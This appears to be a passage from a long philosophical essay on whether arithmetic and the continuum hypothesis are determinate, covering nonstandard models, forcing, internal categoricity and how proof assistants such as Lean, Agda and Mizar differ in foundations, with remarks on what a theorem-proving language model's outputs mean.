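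*The absoluteness of consistency*, a blog post, concludes that c does not code a proof. "Consistent" has a fixed meaning, and "PA is inconsistent" doesn't become true just because some structure makes the corresponding formula true. That seems right, but it leaves open what fixes the meaning.

Adding more axioms would not single out the ordinary numbers. We can take every true arithmetic sentence, introduce a new name d, and add the axioms d > 0, d > 1, d > 2 and so on. Any contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and any finite number of them hold together if d names a large enough ordinary number. The whole list is therefore consistent and holds in some structure, where d names an extra element larger than every ordinary number. Thoralf Skolem discovered such nonstandard models and, according to *Non-Standard Models in a Broader Perspective* (Gaifman, 2004), took them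 as evidence that deductive methods alone cannot capture the intended interpretation of arithmetic.

Every arithmetic sentence has the same truth value in a structure of this last kind as in the ordinary numbers, so such a structure raises only the question of which objects our number words refer to. The structure in which ¬Con(PA) holds also raises the question of which arithmetic sentences are true.

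### Putnam on use and interpretation

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, used results like these to make an argument about meaning. If we don't believe in mysterious mental powers, understanding a language can only consist in how we use it, including the sentences we accept and the observations we test them against. But if we write all of this down as a first-order theory, the theory has many models, and how we use the language doesn't determine which one we mean.

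Putnam's detailed example is about sets and deliberately keeps the natural numbers standard. But he concludes more generally that no interesting first-order theory can determine its own objects, even up to a relabelling. For arithmetic, the argument is that people have adopted a limited stock of axioms and rules and done finitely many calculations. If the axioms are consistent, all of this also fits a structure with an extra element that codes a "contradiction" in them.

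One might reply that causation connects words to things, as encounters with cats connect "cat" to cats. Putnam answers that a causal theory of meaning is "just adding more theory", whose words are as open to reinterpretation as the rest. Button and Walsh (2015), in *Structure and Categoricity*, note that many philosophers reject this answer, because if causation fixes the meaning of "cat", it does so however we interpret the word "causation". This defence is much less promising for numbers, since we have no causal contact with them.

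Putnam thought it was a mistake to separate the use of a language from its interpretation, so he didn't conclude that we have no idea which numbers we are talking about. He proposed that understanding a mathematical sentence means knowing how to verify it. This is close to the provability reading of a language model's states, but Putnam allowed methods of verification to grow, so they are not tied to one formal system.

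### Warren and Waxman's challenge

Warren and Waxman (2016), in *A metasemantic challenge for mathematical determinacy*, ask anyone who believes that arithmetic is determinate to explain what makes it so. They place two constraints on the explanation. It cannot rely on abstract objects to explain facts about human language, and it cannot credit people with abilities that no computer could have. Their argument, applied to arithmetic, is:

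1. If arithmetic is determinate, either the world or our mathematical practice makes it so.
2. The world does not, because numbers are abstract objects and cannot explain what our words mean.
3. Our practice does not, because a computer could simulate it, and by Gödel's theorem no consistent system whose theorems a computer can list settles every arithmetic sentence.

They do not argue that a sentence is indeterminate merely because some system leaves it open, and they point out that hardly anyone takes that argument seriously for PA's Rosser sentence. They also reject the suggestion to look for better axioms. New axioms may settle a particular question, but the enlarged system still leaves others open.

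The third step makes the doubtful assumption that our rules make a sentence determinate only if they let us prove or refute it. Nobody has proved that the machine Antihydra runs forever, but its instructions, which take up only a few lines, seem to determine whether it ever halts. Warren and Waxman could reply that "ever halts" means "halts after finitely many steps", so the example assumes that "finite" already has a definite meaning. The main attempts to answer their challenge make a similar assumption about "finite" or about some notion at least as complicated.

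### Dedekind's theorem

Richard Dedekind's 1888 axioms for the natural numbers include a version of induction that, in modern terms, applies to every collection of numbers. If a collection contains 0, and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, then it contains every number. This rules out the extra element c, because the ordinary numbers form such a collection and c is not among them. PA's weaker induction cannot rule out c, because PA's language cannot express the property of being an ordinary number.

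Dedekind proved that any two structures obeying his axioms are copies of each other. We pair their zeros, then the successors of their zeros, and so on, and induction shows that this pairs every element of both structures. Axioms with this property are *categorical*. Since copies agree on every arithmetic sentence, each sentence would be either true in all such structures or false in all of them.

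The difficulty is the phrase "every collection". Dedekind's axioms need *second-order logic*, which has variables for collections. Leon Henkin showed that we can let these variables range over only some collections without invalidating any of the usual rules of proof. If we leave out the collection of ordinary numbers, c is possible again. Insisting that we mean every collection will hardly help someone who doubts that "finite" is definite, because they will find "every collection of numbers" no clearer. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) objects that this reply defends the uniqueness of the numbers by appealing to the uniqueness of something much more complex.

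The set theorist Joel David Hamkins accepts Dedekind's theorem but holds that there are many universes of sets. As Button and Walsh explain, he concludes that "every collection" has no single meaning. He extends his doubts to arithmetic. Each universe has its own natural numbers, and he has proposed that the numbers of any universe look nonstandard from some other universe.

The philosopher Peter Koellner disagrees. He finds "no convincing case" for rival arithmetics, given how clear our conception of the natural numbers is (quoted in Cheng 2026, *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*). Cheng is less sure that it is clear, because Harvey Friedman has found arithmetic statements that seem to require very large cardinals to prove. But a question can have an answer even if finding it takes strong axioms. Friedman's statement about graphs is a Π1 sentence, so if it is false, a computer could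 check a counterexample. Cheng's own proposal is about how well we can justify choosing between rival axioms, not whether one of them is true.

### Kurt, Michael and Lean's `Nat`

Charles Parsons uses a version of Dedekind's theorem that doesn't require us to say what the variables for collections range over. He imagines two speakers, Kurt and Michael, who each have their own words for "number", "zero" and "successor". They learn each other's words, and each accepts induction for properties expressed in the other's vocabulary as well. They can then define a function f that pairs their numbers:

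```
f(Kurt's 0)                =  Michael's 0
f(Kurt's successor of n)   =  Michael's successor of f(n)
```

Induction shows that f pairs all of Kurt's numbers with all of Michael's and preserves addition and multiplication. So for any arithmetic sentence φ, Kurt and Michael can prove that φ holds of Kurt's numbers if and only if it holds of Michael's. If Kurt accepts Con(PA) and Michael accepts ¬Con(PA), one of them is wrong. The result is called *internal categoricity* because the proof stays within the speakers' own language. The logician Jouko Väänänen has given a version that doesn't use second-order logic.

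Lean can prove a theorem of this kind about its own type `Nat`. *Equivalence of naturals*, from Terence Tao's Lean companion to his analysis textbook, defines a system of natural numbers as a type with a zero and a successor function that obey Dedekind's axioms: zero is not a successor, different numbers have different successors, and induction holds for every property `P` of the numbers. Lean's own natural numbers satisfy this definition, and any two structures that satisfy it can be matched in exactly one way that preserves zero and successors. Tao leaves most of the proofs as exercises, marked `sorry`, so a prover could earn rewards by completing them.

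However, the theorem doesn't show that `Nat` contains only ordinary numbers. If Lean is consistent, its theorems also hold in some structure where ¬Con(Lean) is true and `Nat` has extra elements. In that structure, `P` ranges only over the properties that the structure includes, and being an ordinary number isn't one of them. nLab's *Peano arithmetic* states a similar result for any *topos*, a kind of mathematical universe with its own internal logic. Each topos has at most one system of natural numbers, up to relabelling, but the numbers in different toposes need not match.

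Defenders of internal categoricity accept this limit. *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (2022) quotes a book by Button and Walsh, who grant that no internal result can single out one structure in the logician's sense. Such a result can show "intolerance", meaning that rival answers to the same arithmetic question cannot both hold within one language. In their earlier 2015 survey, Button and Walsh conclude that internal categoricity helps people establish that they are doing the same arithmetic, but does nothing to answer Putnam.

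In *Arithmetical pluralism and the objectivity of syntax*, Picollo and Waxman (2024) raise another objection on behalf of *pluralists*, who believe that apparently conflicting arithmetics can each be true in its own language. Kurt and Michael contradict each other only after they combine their languages, and pluralists need not accept that the two should be combined. If Michael refuses to apply induction to Kurt's word "number", the proof fails.

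### Computation, time and infinite rules

Another reply starts from the fact that people can add. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no computer could carry out addition in a nonstandard model of PA, even if we labelled every element with an ordinary number. Such a model has an extra element, beyond the ordinary numbers, that is divisible by the nth prime whenever PA proves the nth arithmetic sentence and not divisible by it whenever PA refutes that sentence. A computer that could add in the model could search for this element's remainder on division by each prime. It could then sort every sentence into two groups, with all those PA proves in one and all those it refutes in the other. A variant of Gödel's argument shows that no program can do this.

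So if our addition is computable, our numbers are the ordinary ones. But Button and Walsh point out that this argument requires a notion of computability that does not already depend on arithmetic. A computation has to end after finitely many steps, and if "finitely many" could include c, a machine could run for c steps and still count as finishing.

Hartry Field tries to use physics to give "finite" a definite meaning. In Warren and Waxman's account, his proposal starts with sets of events that have a first and a last member, and in which any two events are at least a second apart. If no such set is infinite, we can call a collection finite when we can pair its members with the events in one of these sets. If time also goes on forever, there are enough events for every finite collection. We can then rule out c by adding the axiom that every number has only finitely many predecessors.

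Parsons objects that if our mathematical concepts could not exclude unintended interpretations, nobody would trust our physical concepts to do so. It would also be strange if the twin prime conjecture had a definite truth value only because the universe will never end. Field has some sympathy with this kind of complaint, but writes, "I don't know any other way to secure determinacy".

Picollo and Waxman mention another proposal, Warren's 2021 argument that people can follow infinitary rules such as Carnap's ω-rule, with which PA settles every arithmetic sentence. But Warren's earlier paper with Waxman gives a good reason to doubt this, because following the rule seems to require abilities that no computer has. A single general argument for all the rule's infinitely many premises would not help, because a computer could check that too. In another joint paper, they argue that supertasks, which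 would complete infinitely many steps in a finite time, do not help to explain determinacy either.

In *Arithmetic is Determinate*, Goodsell (2021) responds to Field and to Warren and Waxman. He uses a logic with words for possibility and plural expressions such as "some things" to prove that arithmetic is determinate. A sceptic can accept the proof as valid and still ask what makes those expressions definite.

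### If proofs are definite, so are numbers

Each of these replies assumes something the sceptic could question. But the same doubts apply to provability. A derivation in Lean is a finite text, so if "finite" has no definite meaning, neither does "provable in Lean". If Lean is consistent and our use of "finite" doesn't rule out extra elements like c, one of them could code a "derivation" of 0 = 1 by Lean's rules. On that interpretation, Lean would prove 0 = 1.

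We can also translate every arithmetic sentence into a sentence about strings. We write each number as a string of strokes, add two strings by writing one after the other, and multiply them by replacing each stroke in one with a copy of the other. So if it is definite which finite strings there are, it is also definite which numbers there are, and every arithmetic sentence is true or false.

Putnam and Koellner used the link between arithmetic and strings against pluralists, who might want many arithmetics but only one standard of what counts as a proof. Warren replied that a pluralist can have both, because a nonstandard element such as c does not code a real proof. Picollo and Waxman argue in response that pluralism about arithmetic leads to pluralism about proofs. Their reason is that part of what makes a theory arithmetic is that we can use its numbers to count things, including the characters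 in a text. They don't think this refutes pluralism, because a pluralist can consistently accept several arithmetics, each paired with its own notion of proof.

Button and Walsh describe an objection to the sceptic who gives up definite proofs along with definite numbers. The theorems about nonstandard models are about formulas of finite length, so a sceptic who relies on them already uses the disputed notion of "finite". This is a good reason not to be a sceptic, but it doesn't explain how "finite" gets its definite meaning.

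Somebody might read a language model's states as definite thoughts about what Lean can prove, but deny that they are definite thoughts about numbers. If Lean is Σ1-sound, it refutes every false Π1 sentence and no true one. So if it is always definite whether Lean can refute a sentence, then every Π1 sentence is definitely true or false, including Goldbach's conjecture and Con(Lean).

One can still deny that more complicated sentences, such as the twin prime conjecture, have a definite truth value. Some nonstandard models agree with the ordinary numbers on every Σ1 and Π1 sentence but disagree on others. But one would have to explain how a prover's thoughts could exclude every structure that is wrong about derivations without also excluding these models. Understanding what a finite text is would exclude all nonstandard models, because a number can be written as a string of strokes, which is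 also a finite text. The explanation also cannot be that the prover has dealt with every derivation, because most are too long for any kernel to check.

Someone who thinks neither provability nor truth is definite cannot use the argument from checker rewards, because it assumes that being provable in Lean differs from being true. Gödel showed that if Lean is consistent, then its Gödel sentence G is true and Lean does not prove it, and this conditional holds even in nonstandard models. But on the sceptic's view, "Lean is consistent" would be true on some interpretations and false on others, so the sceptic could not assert that some truth lacks a proof. Whether a particular kernel accepted a particular file on a particular day would still be definite, but neither the truth reading nor the provability reading is about that.

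## The continuum hypothesis and questions that may have no answer

If Lean is consistent, then Con(Lean) is true but Lean cannot prove it. A consistent Lean also cannot settle the continuum hypothesis (CH), but CH may have no truth value. Georg Cantor posed the hypothesis in 1878, and set theorists and philosophers still disagree about whether it is true, false or neither.

### Cantor's question as a statement about types

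Two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members one to one. The even numbers are the same size as all the natural numbers, because we can pair 0 with 0, 2 with 1, 4 with 2 and so on. Cantor proved that any attempt to pair the natural numbers with the real numbers leaves some real numbers over, so there are more real numbers. CH denies that there is a size in between. As Blue explains in *What is it to be a solution to Cantor's Continuum Problem?*, this means that we can pair off the members of any infinite set of reals either with the natural numbers or with all the reals. In Lean, we can write this as

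```
∀ S : Set ℝ, S.Countable ∨ Nonempty (S ≃ ℝ)
```

S can be any set of real numbers. `S.Countable` means S is finite or the same size as the natural numbers. `S ≃ ℝ` is the type of one-to-one pairings between S and the real numbers, and `Nonempty` means at least one such pairing exists.

This is not a sentence of arithmetic. Each real number can be coded as a set of natural numbers, so S amounts to a set of sets of numbers. Bresolin and Mamino proved that Lean and ZFC∞ have the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, but even that language has variables only for numbers and sets of numbers.

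### Universes with different answers

To show that ZFC cannot prove a sentence, logicians look for a universe of sets in which the axioms of ZFC hold and the sentence fails. Kurt Gödel used this method to show that ZFC cannot disprove the continuum hypothesis, and Paul Cohen later used it to show that ZFC cannot prove it either.

There are as many real numbers as sets of natural numbers, and the smallest uncountable size is called ℵ₁. So CH says there are exactly ℵ₁ sets of natural numbers. In 1938 Gödel showed that ZFC, if consistent, cannot refute CH. He used a universe called L, which grows in stages, each adding only sets that a formula can define from sets already present. Every set of natural numbers in L appears at a stage with only countably many stages before it. There are ℵ₁ such stages, and each contains only countably many sets. L therefore has only ℵ₁ sets of natural numbers,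 and CH is true in it.

In 1963 Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove CH either. His method, *forcing*, enlarges a universe by adding new sets. Let ℵ₂ be the next size after ℵ₁. Cohen added a new set of natural numbers for each of ℵ₂ labels, using only finite lists of decisions such as "5 is in set a, but 8 is not in set b". Any such list can be extended to make sets a and b differ, so all the new sets are different. The enlarged universe therefore has at least ℵ₂ sets of natural numbers.

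CH then fails, provided that ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are still different sizes. The enlarged universe also has new functions, and one of them could match ℵ₁ things with ℵ₂ things. Cohen's lists rule this out because any collection of lists, any two of which contradict each other, is countable. Each value of a new function therefore has only countably many candidates, so a function with ℵ₁ inputs takes at most ℵ₁ values and can't reach all ℵ₂ things.

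The same method works for Lean. In *is continuum hypothesis true in Lean?*, Lau (2018) asked other Lean users about the universe of sets that Lean can construct. Gabriel Ebner replied that when we interpret Lean in set theory, its types become sets in a surrounding universe, and Lean's version of CH is true if and only if CH is true in that universe. We can choose a universe where CH is true or one where it is false. So if Lean is consistent, it proves neither CH nor its negation, and a prover could not properly earn a reward for either.

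### Two computer-checked proofs of independence

Forcing sounds impossible if taken literally, because the universe already contains every set and we cannot add another. The two main computer-checked proofs avoid this difficulty in different ways.

The Flypitch project used Lean 3, the previous version of Lean. *A Formal Proof of the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (Han and van Doorn, 2020) replaces "true" and "false" with a larger range of truth values. A statement such as "5 is in set a" gets a value between the two extremes, which represents all the ways of completing the decisions in which 5 ends up in set a. The axioms of ZFC get the top value, and the rules of proof preserve it. CH gets the bottom value when the values are based on Cohen's lists, so ZFC cannot prove it. ZFC cannot refute CH either, because a different range of values gives it the top value.

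Their first paper, *A formalization of forcing and the unprovability of the continuum hypothesis* (2019), covered only the first half. The second half was harder. To make CH fail, it is enough to find one size in between, but to make it true they had to exclude every possible one. Their library about sets with these truth values grew from 2,723 lines to 7,020. The final theorem is

```
theorem independence_of_CH : independent ZFC CH_f
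```

where `CH_f` is the formula for CH, and `independent` means that ZFC proves neither the formula nor its negation.

This theorem is about ZFC, not about Lean's own system. Textbooks usually add the assumption that ZFC is consistent, but Lean doesn't need it because it can prove Con(ZFC). If Lean is consistent, it cannot prove the corresponding theorem about itself, because that theorem would imply Con(Lean). A prover could therefore earn a reward for showing that ZFC cannot settle CH, but not for showing that Lean's own system cannot settle it.

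Gunther, Pagano and colleagues (2022), in *The formal verification of the ctm approach to forcing*, worked in Isabelle/ZF, which is based on set theory. They start from a *countable transitive model*, a countable set that satisfies the axioms of ZFC and contains all the members of its members. They can extend this model by adding actual sets from outside it. They prove that if there is a countable transitive model of ZFC, it has one extension in which CH is true and another in which CH is false. This theorem is about models, and they did not formalise the conclusion about what ZFC can prove. But their proof needs only a system about as strong as ZF, while the Flypitch proof relies on Lean's universes. They also found that 22 instances of the axiom of Replacement are enough for the constructions.

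### How CH differs from an unprovable arithmetic sentence

If ZFC is consistent, Con(ZFC) also holds in some structures that satisfy ZFC and fails in others. However, the structures in which it fails contain extra "numbers" after all the ordinary ones, so we can say what is wrong with them. Forcing doesn't add any natural numbers, so every arithmetic sentence keeps its truth value, even when CH changes from true to false.

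Choosing a universe with more sets doesn't settle CH, even if we consider L defective too because it contains only definable sets. Adding sets can make CH true as well as false. If CH is false in some universe, another kind of forcing makes it true by adding a list of length ℵ₁ that includes every set of natural numbers, without adding any new sets of natural numbers. Cohen's method can then make CH false again, and we can keep alternating forever.

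Forcing doesn't change which arithmetic sentences are true, so adding CH to ZFC makes no new ones provable. If ZFC with CH proves an arithmetic sentence, that sentence holds in a universe enlarged by forcing to make CH true. The original universe has the same natural numbers, so the sentence holds there too, and ZFC can prove it without CH. The same argument works for the negation of CH, and for Lean in place of ZFC. Adding CH to Lean's axioms might shorten the proofs of some arithmetic theorems, but it wouldn't make new ones provable. Adding Con(Lean) does make new ones provable, including Con(Lean) itself.

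Large cardinal axioms settle many arithmetic sentences, including Con(ZFC) and Con(Lean), but Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed in the 1960s that the usual ones do not settle CH. A forcing that is small compared with, say, an inaccessible cardinal can change whether CH holds, and the cardinal stays inaccessible afterwards.

The generalised continuum hypothesis says that for any infinite set, there is no size strictly between it and the set of its subsets. *The generalized continuum hypothesis above a strongly compact cardinal* (You, 2026) proves that if this holds for all infinite sets smaller than a strongly compact cardinal, a kind of very large infinite cardinal, then it holds for all infinite sets. This answers an old question from the set theorist W. Hugh Woodin, but it doesn't settle CH, because CH is the first case of the generalised hypothesis and the theorem assumes it.

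Anyone who trusts Lean's proofs already has a reason to accept Con(Lean), but trusting ZFC or Lean gives no reason to prefer CH to its negation.

### The search for an answer

Gödel believed that CH has an answer and that ZFC is too weak to decide it. He suggested looking for new axioms that we could justify and that would settle it. One candidate is V = L, which says that L contains every set in V, the universe of all sets. It makes CH true but rules out many large cardinals, and most set theorists, including Gödel, have rejected it. Blue lists other proposals and observes that almost all of them contradict one another.

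Woodin's optimism comes partly from an earlier success with projective determinacy, an axiom about games in which two players take turns choosing natural numbers forever. Under this axiom, one player has a winning strategy in every game in a wide class. ZFC cannot prove the axiom, but it follows from large cardinals, and Woodin believes it is true. *Cardinal Characteristics and Computability* (2025) quotes his comment that such axioms became evident only after a great deal of work, which he thinks shows that "the discovery of mathematical truth is not a purely formal endeavor".

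Woodin's first approach to CH used a stronger logic, which he called Ω-logic, and produced evidence that CH is false. He later turned to *Ultimate L*, a universe that would be as orderly as L but have room for large cardinals, and in which CH would be true. Blue explains why this might count as an answer even though forcing can still make CH false. A *generic multiverse* consists of all the universes that forcing can reach from one another. If Ultimate L exists, it is the one universe in its generic multiverse from which forcing leads to all the others. Woodin's supporters can then argue that this universe is what we mean by "all sets".

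The philosopher Lingamneni objects that this replaces the original question with an easier one. The hope for Ultimate L also rests largely on how many questions it would answer, as if, in Lingamneni's words, "any answer will do". Blue replies that mathematicians use proof as their criterion for truth and never check their theorems against an independent picture of the sets or numbers, so it is unfair to demand more for CH. This reply is reasonable, but a proof of CH from "V is Ultimate L" can persuade only people who accept that axiom. The set theorist Stevo Todorcevic says in Scientific American's *Dispute over Infinity Divides Mathematicians* that the proposed new axioms "are not self-evident".

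Recent work has made Woodin's programme look less secure. The programme depends on *HOD*, the collection of sets that we can define using ordinals and whose members, members of members and so on we can define in the same way. Woodin proved that if there is an extendible cardinal, which is a very large kind of cardinal, then V is either very close to HOD or very far from it. As *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals* (2026) explains, his HOD conjecture is that ZFC proves V is close to HOD whenever such a cardinal exists. If V were Ultimate L, every set would be in HOD.

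Juan Aguilera, Joan Bagaria and Philipp Lücke have since defined two new kinds of large cardinal, called exacting and ultraexacting. According to *Large cardinals beyond HOD* (2025), an extendible cardinal below an ultraexacting one would put V far from HOD. So if ZFC is consistent with such a pair, the HOD conjecture is false. Woodin had considered an equivalent of the ultraexacting cardinals years earlier but doubted they were consistent with ZFC. *Is Mathematics Mostly Chaos or Mostly Order?* (Quanta Magazine, June 2025) quoted him as saying that people should be "very, very careful". He still thought V was close to HOD, and he was writing a long manuscript on his latest approach to Ultimate L. Hamkins and Yao's *The Contingent HOD Dichotomy* (November 2026) still described his view as a conjecture.

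### Reasons to think there is no single answer

The logician Solomon Feferman accepted that every arithmetic sentence is true or false, but he thought CH is not a definite question. His main reason was that CH depends on the idea of an arbitrary set of natural numbers, one that need not follow any rule. He considered this idea inherently vague, and thought making it precise, for example by allowing only definable sets, would change what it is about. According to Blue, Feferman also complained that research on Ultimate L relied on "highly unusual" assumptions that mathematicians in general would almost certainly never accept.

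Feferman also proposed a logical test for definiteness, which CH passes if a particular set theory can prove "CH or not CH". The theory assumes "φ or not φ" when φ is about the members of a given set, but not when φ is about all sets. It treats the real numbers as a set, but doesn't assume that the sets of real numbers, which CH is about, form a set too. Feferman conjectured that the theory could not prove "CH or not CH", and Michael Rathjen later proved this. The test makes Feferman's position precise, but it won't persuade his opponents, because the theory's rules already treat statements about all sets as less definite than statements about the members of one set.

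Feferman's opponents can appeal to an argument like Dedekind's. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1930 that if "every collection" has its full meaning, any two universes that satisfy the axioms of set theory are copies of each other as far up as the smaller one goes. CH is then either true in all of them or false in all of them. But this assumes that "every collection" has a definite meaning, which Feferman denied.

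Hamkins thinks that none of the many universes of sets is the real one. *Formalism 25* (2025) quotes his claim that CH is already settled by what we know about how it behaves in these universes, so that it "can no longer be settled in the manner formerly hoped for". The hope, he says, was to find an obviously true axiom that implies CH or its negation. He argues that set theorists would not find such an axiom obviously true, because it would conflict with their long experience of working both in universes where CH holds and in universes where it fails.

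In September 2026, Hamkins gave a talk titled *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom* (2026), an idea he had earlier developed as a thought experiment about calculus. Suppose Newton and Leibniz had based calculus on an exact theory of infinitely small numbers. Mathematicians would have wanted to know that there is only one such number system, and CH makes this provable for the standard construction. They might then have come to regard CH as obvious. The story suggests that our attitude to CH is partly a historical accident. It doesn't show that CH lacks a truth value, since a historical accident could also have led us to overlook a truth.

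Mark Balaguer reached a similar conclusion about CH from a theory of what mathematical objects exist. On his view, all the mathematical objects that could exist do exist, so every consistent theory correctly describes some of them. This would explain how we can know about mathematical objects without having any contact with them, since any consistent theory we invent will be about some of them. ZFC with CH and ZFC with the negation of CH describe different sets. CH is true without qualification only if it holds in every structure that fits our full conception of sets, so if that conception doesn't settle CH, neither answer is correct.

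On Balaguer's view, if ZFC is consistent, ZFC plus ¬Con(ZFC) also describes something. He can still reject ¬Con(ZFC) as a claim about numbers, because the structures that satisfy this theory contain extra "numbers" that our conception of the natural numbers excludes. It is much less clear that anything in our conception of sets excludes either answer to CH.

### What a prover could be missing

People who believe in many universes of sets can say that a sentence about sets is true outright only if it holds in every acceptable universe. If every structure that satisfies ZFC is acceptable, the sentences that are true outright are exactly those ZFC proves. This is because when ZFC doesn't prove a sentence, ZFC plus its negation is consistent and so holds in some structure, where the sentence fails. But then Con(ZFC) would not be true outright either, because it fails in some structures with extra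 "numbers".

If we accept only universes with the ordinary natural numbers, every arithmetic sentence has the same truth value in all of them. If Lean is consistent, Con(Lean) is then a truth that Lean cannot prove. CH can still hold in some of these universes and fail in others, so it would have no truth value on this view. The provability reading of a prover's states would therefore leave out some truths about numbers, but no truth about CH.

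Even if CH is neither true nor false, that would not show that a model's state about CH means "CH is provable in Lean", because the provability claim is definitely false if Lean is consistent. A model that accepted CH would be mistaken if its state meant that CH is provable, but if its state meant that CH is true, it would have taken a side on a question with no answer. If Woodin is right that there is an answer, then either CH or its negation is another truth that a model could not be rewarded for proving, as long as the Lean checker works properly.

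## Different proof assistants, different foundations

On the provability reading, what a model means depends on the system behind its checker. Suppose developers train three models, one with Lean, one with Isabelle/HOL and one with Mizar, and all three come to accept that there are infinitely many primes. The first model's state would mean that Lean proves this, the second's that Isabelle/HOL proves it, and the third's that Mizar proves it, so the models would mean three different things by the same answer.

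Some ordinary claims work this way. If a British driver says driving on the left is legal and a French driver says it isn't, they don't disagree, because each means legal at home. If theorems are like traffic rules, the content of a model's state is *relative to its checker*. We can test this comparison by looking at where proof assistants differ.

### Six proof assistants

Avigad's *Foundations* (2020) sorts proof assistants into three families by foundation. In set theory, everything is a set, including numbers and functions. In simple type theory, or higher-order logic, every object has a type, but types are not objects, so we can't state that there is a type with exactly two members. In dependent type theory, types are objects too, and a type can depend on a number, as the type of lists of length n does.

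| Proof assistant | Foundation | Excluded middle and choice | Approximate strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | dependent type theory | optional, but Mathlib uses both freely | ZFC∞ |
| Rocq | dependent type theory | optional | about ZFC∞ with both added |
| Isabelle/HOL | simple type theory | both | well below ZFC |
| Mizar | set theory with universes | both | above ZFC∞ |
| Metamath (main library) | set theory, with universes available | both | ZFC, or above ZFC∞ with universes |
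| Cubical Agda | dependent type theory with univalence | neither built in | well below ZFC |

Here, one system counts as stronger than another if it proves the other's consistency. Forster (1998) points out in *Weak Systems of Set Theory related to HOL* that two consistent systems can't each prove the other's consistency, because of the second incompleteness theorem.

According to Paulson (2022), in *Is Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory the foundation of mathematics?*, higher-order logic has the strength of Saunders Mac Lane's set theory. This is a restricted form of Ernst Zermelo's set theory of 1908, in which a formula that picks out a subset may not quantify over all sets (Roux 2015, *Embedding Z (or other ZFC fragments) in HOL*). Mizar's foundation is much stronger. It has an axiom that every set belongs to a universe, a set closed under the usual ways of forming new sets. The axiom implies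 that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which is enough to prove Con(Lean).

Whether a proof assistant assumes excluded middle and choice affects what its proofs contain. In Agda, a proof that for every number x there is a prime at least as large is also a program that takes x and returns such a prime. In Lean, a proof of the usual statement guarantees only that such a prime exists. Agda's proof therefore contains more information, but the two systems don't disagree about primes.

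### Two meanings of "equal"

Lean and Cubical Agda do seem to contradict each other about equality. In Lean, an equation is a statement, and Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Let `Bool` be the type whose only members are `true` and `false`. Lean accepts

```
example (p q : Bool = Bool) : p = q := rfl
```

where p and q are any two proofs that `Bool` equals itself, and `rfl` is the standard proof that a thing equals itself.

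Cubical Agda proves the opposite. It follows *univalent foundations*, an approach associated with the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, whose principle of *univalence* turns any way of matching two types into a proof that they are equal. The refutation goes as follows:

1. We can match `Bool` with itself in two ways, by leaving both members alone or by swapping them.
2. By univalence, leaving them alone gives a proof p that `Bool` equals itself, and swapping them gives a proof q.
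3. A proof that two types are equal lets us carry members of one type over to the other. Carrying `true` along p gives `true`, and carrying it along q gives `false`.
4. If p and q were equal, the results would be equal too, so `true` would equal `false`. So p and q are different.

Adding univalence, stated with Lean's own equals sign, to Lean's axioms would make Lean inconsistent. So Lean and a system where univalence holds can't both be right if they mean the same thing by "equal".

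The rules for equality suggest that Lean and univalent foundations don't mean the same thing by it. In Lean, an equation holds or fails, and a proof of it carries no further information. In univalent foundations, a proof of an equation is one particular way of identifying two things, which topologists can think of as a path from one point to another. Nawrocki, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *A Certifying Proof Assistant for Synthetic Mathematics in Lean*, use the circle as an example. In univalent foundations, we can describe the circle by a point called `base` and a loop from that point back to itself, and prove that the type `base = base` is the type of integers. Each integer counts how many times a path goes round the circle, with negative numbers for the other direction.

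Nawrocki and colleagues are building tools that interpret such theorems inside Lean without using Lean's equals sign for `base = base`. In one interpretation, it becomes the collection of reversible arrows from a point to itself, which Lean can prove to match the integers. Similarly, `Bool = Bool` can be translated as `Bool ≃ Bool`, Lean's notation for the type of one-to-one pairings of `Bool` with itself, and Lean can prove that this type has two different members. Lean therefore accepts Cubical Agda's theorem when it is translated this way.

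A model trained with Lean and one trained with Cubical Agda could therefore give opposite answers about whether any two proofs of `Bool = Bool` are equal, and both be right. But this doesn't favour the provability reading, because the truth reading also allows two models to use one word in different senses. The difference also doesn't extend to every equation, since Cubical Agda, like Lean, proves that any two proofs of 2 + 2 = 4 are equal.

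### Dividing by zero

Lean also proves that 1/0 = 0. As with the zeta function at 1, division by 0 must have some value in Lean, and 0 is a convenient choice. In a discussion among Doll, Gouezel and colleagues (2023), Kevin Buzzard gave the standard example of why this helps, which is that (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds without any condition on c, because both sides are 0 when c is 0.

Other proof assistants treat division by zero differently. Agda's division requires a proof that the divisor isn't zero, according to Mulligan (2015), in *Adventures in Formalization 4*. In the same exchange, Mario Carneiro (2015) explained that in Metamath 1/0 is the empty set, because zero is not a permitted divisor. The empty set isn't one of Metamath's complex numbers, so 1/0 is not 0 there. A system could also let some statements be neither true nor false, but Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what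 do we get when we divide by zero?*, objects that this would mean giving up classical logic.

So Lean proves "1/0 = 0" and Metamath refutes it, but neither is wrong about numbers. In Lean, a/b = c means that either b isn't 0 and b times c is a, or b and c are both 0. When b isn't 0, this is ordinary division. A contributor to *Division and Mod by 0*, a discussion among Rocq users, adds that conventional proofs are unaffected, because a mathematician who divides has already checked that the divisor isn't zero.

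Definitions produce other differences of this sort. Set theorists usually define a natural number as the set of all smaller ones, so they can prove that 2 is a member of 3. In Lean, 3 isn't a set, so whether 2 belongs to it doesn't normally come up. Mizar treats the natural number 2 and the real number 2 as the same object, while Lean treats them as objects of different types. None of these disagreements is about a sentence of arithmetic, whose only operations are addition and multiplication.

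### Why sound systems never contradict each other

When one system proves an arithmetic sentence and another refutes it, the disagreement is much harder to explain away.

```
1.  If S is sound, φ is true.
2.  If T is sound, ¬φ is true.
3.  φ and ¬φ are not both true.
4.  So S and T are not both sound.
```

Two systems that are sound for arithmetic can therefore differ on an arithmetical sentence only when one settles it and the other leaves it open. If the systems in the table are sound, Lean proves Con(ZFC), which Isabelle/HOL doesn't, and Mizar proves Con(Lean), which Lean doesn't. Paulson suspects that such differences rarely affect ordinary mathematics. He takes the wide range of topics formalised in Isabelle/HOL as evidence that a system of about that strength might be enough for nearly all of it.

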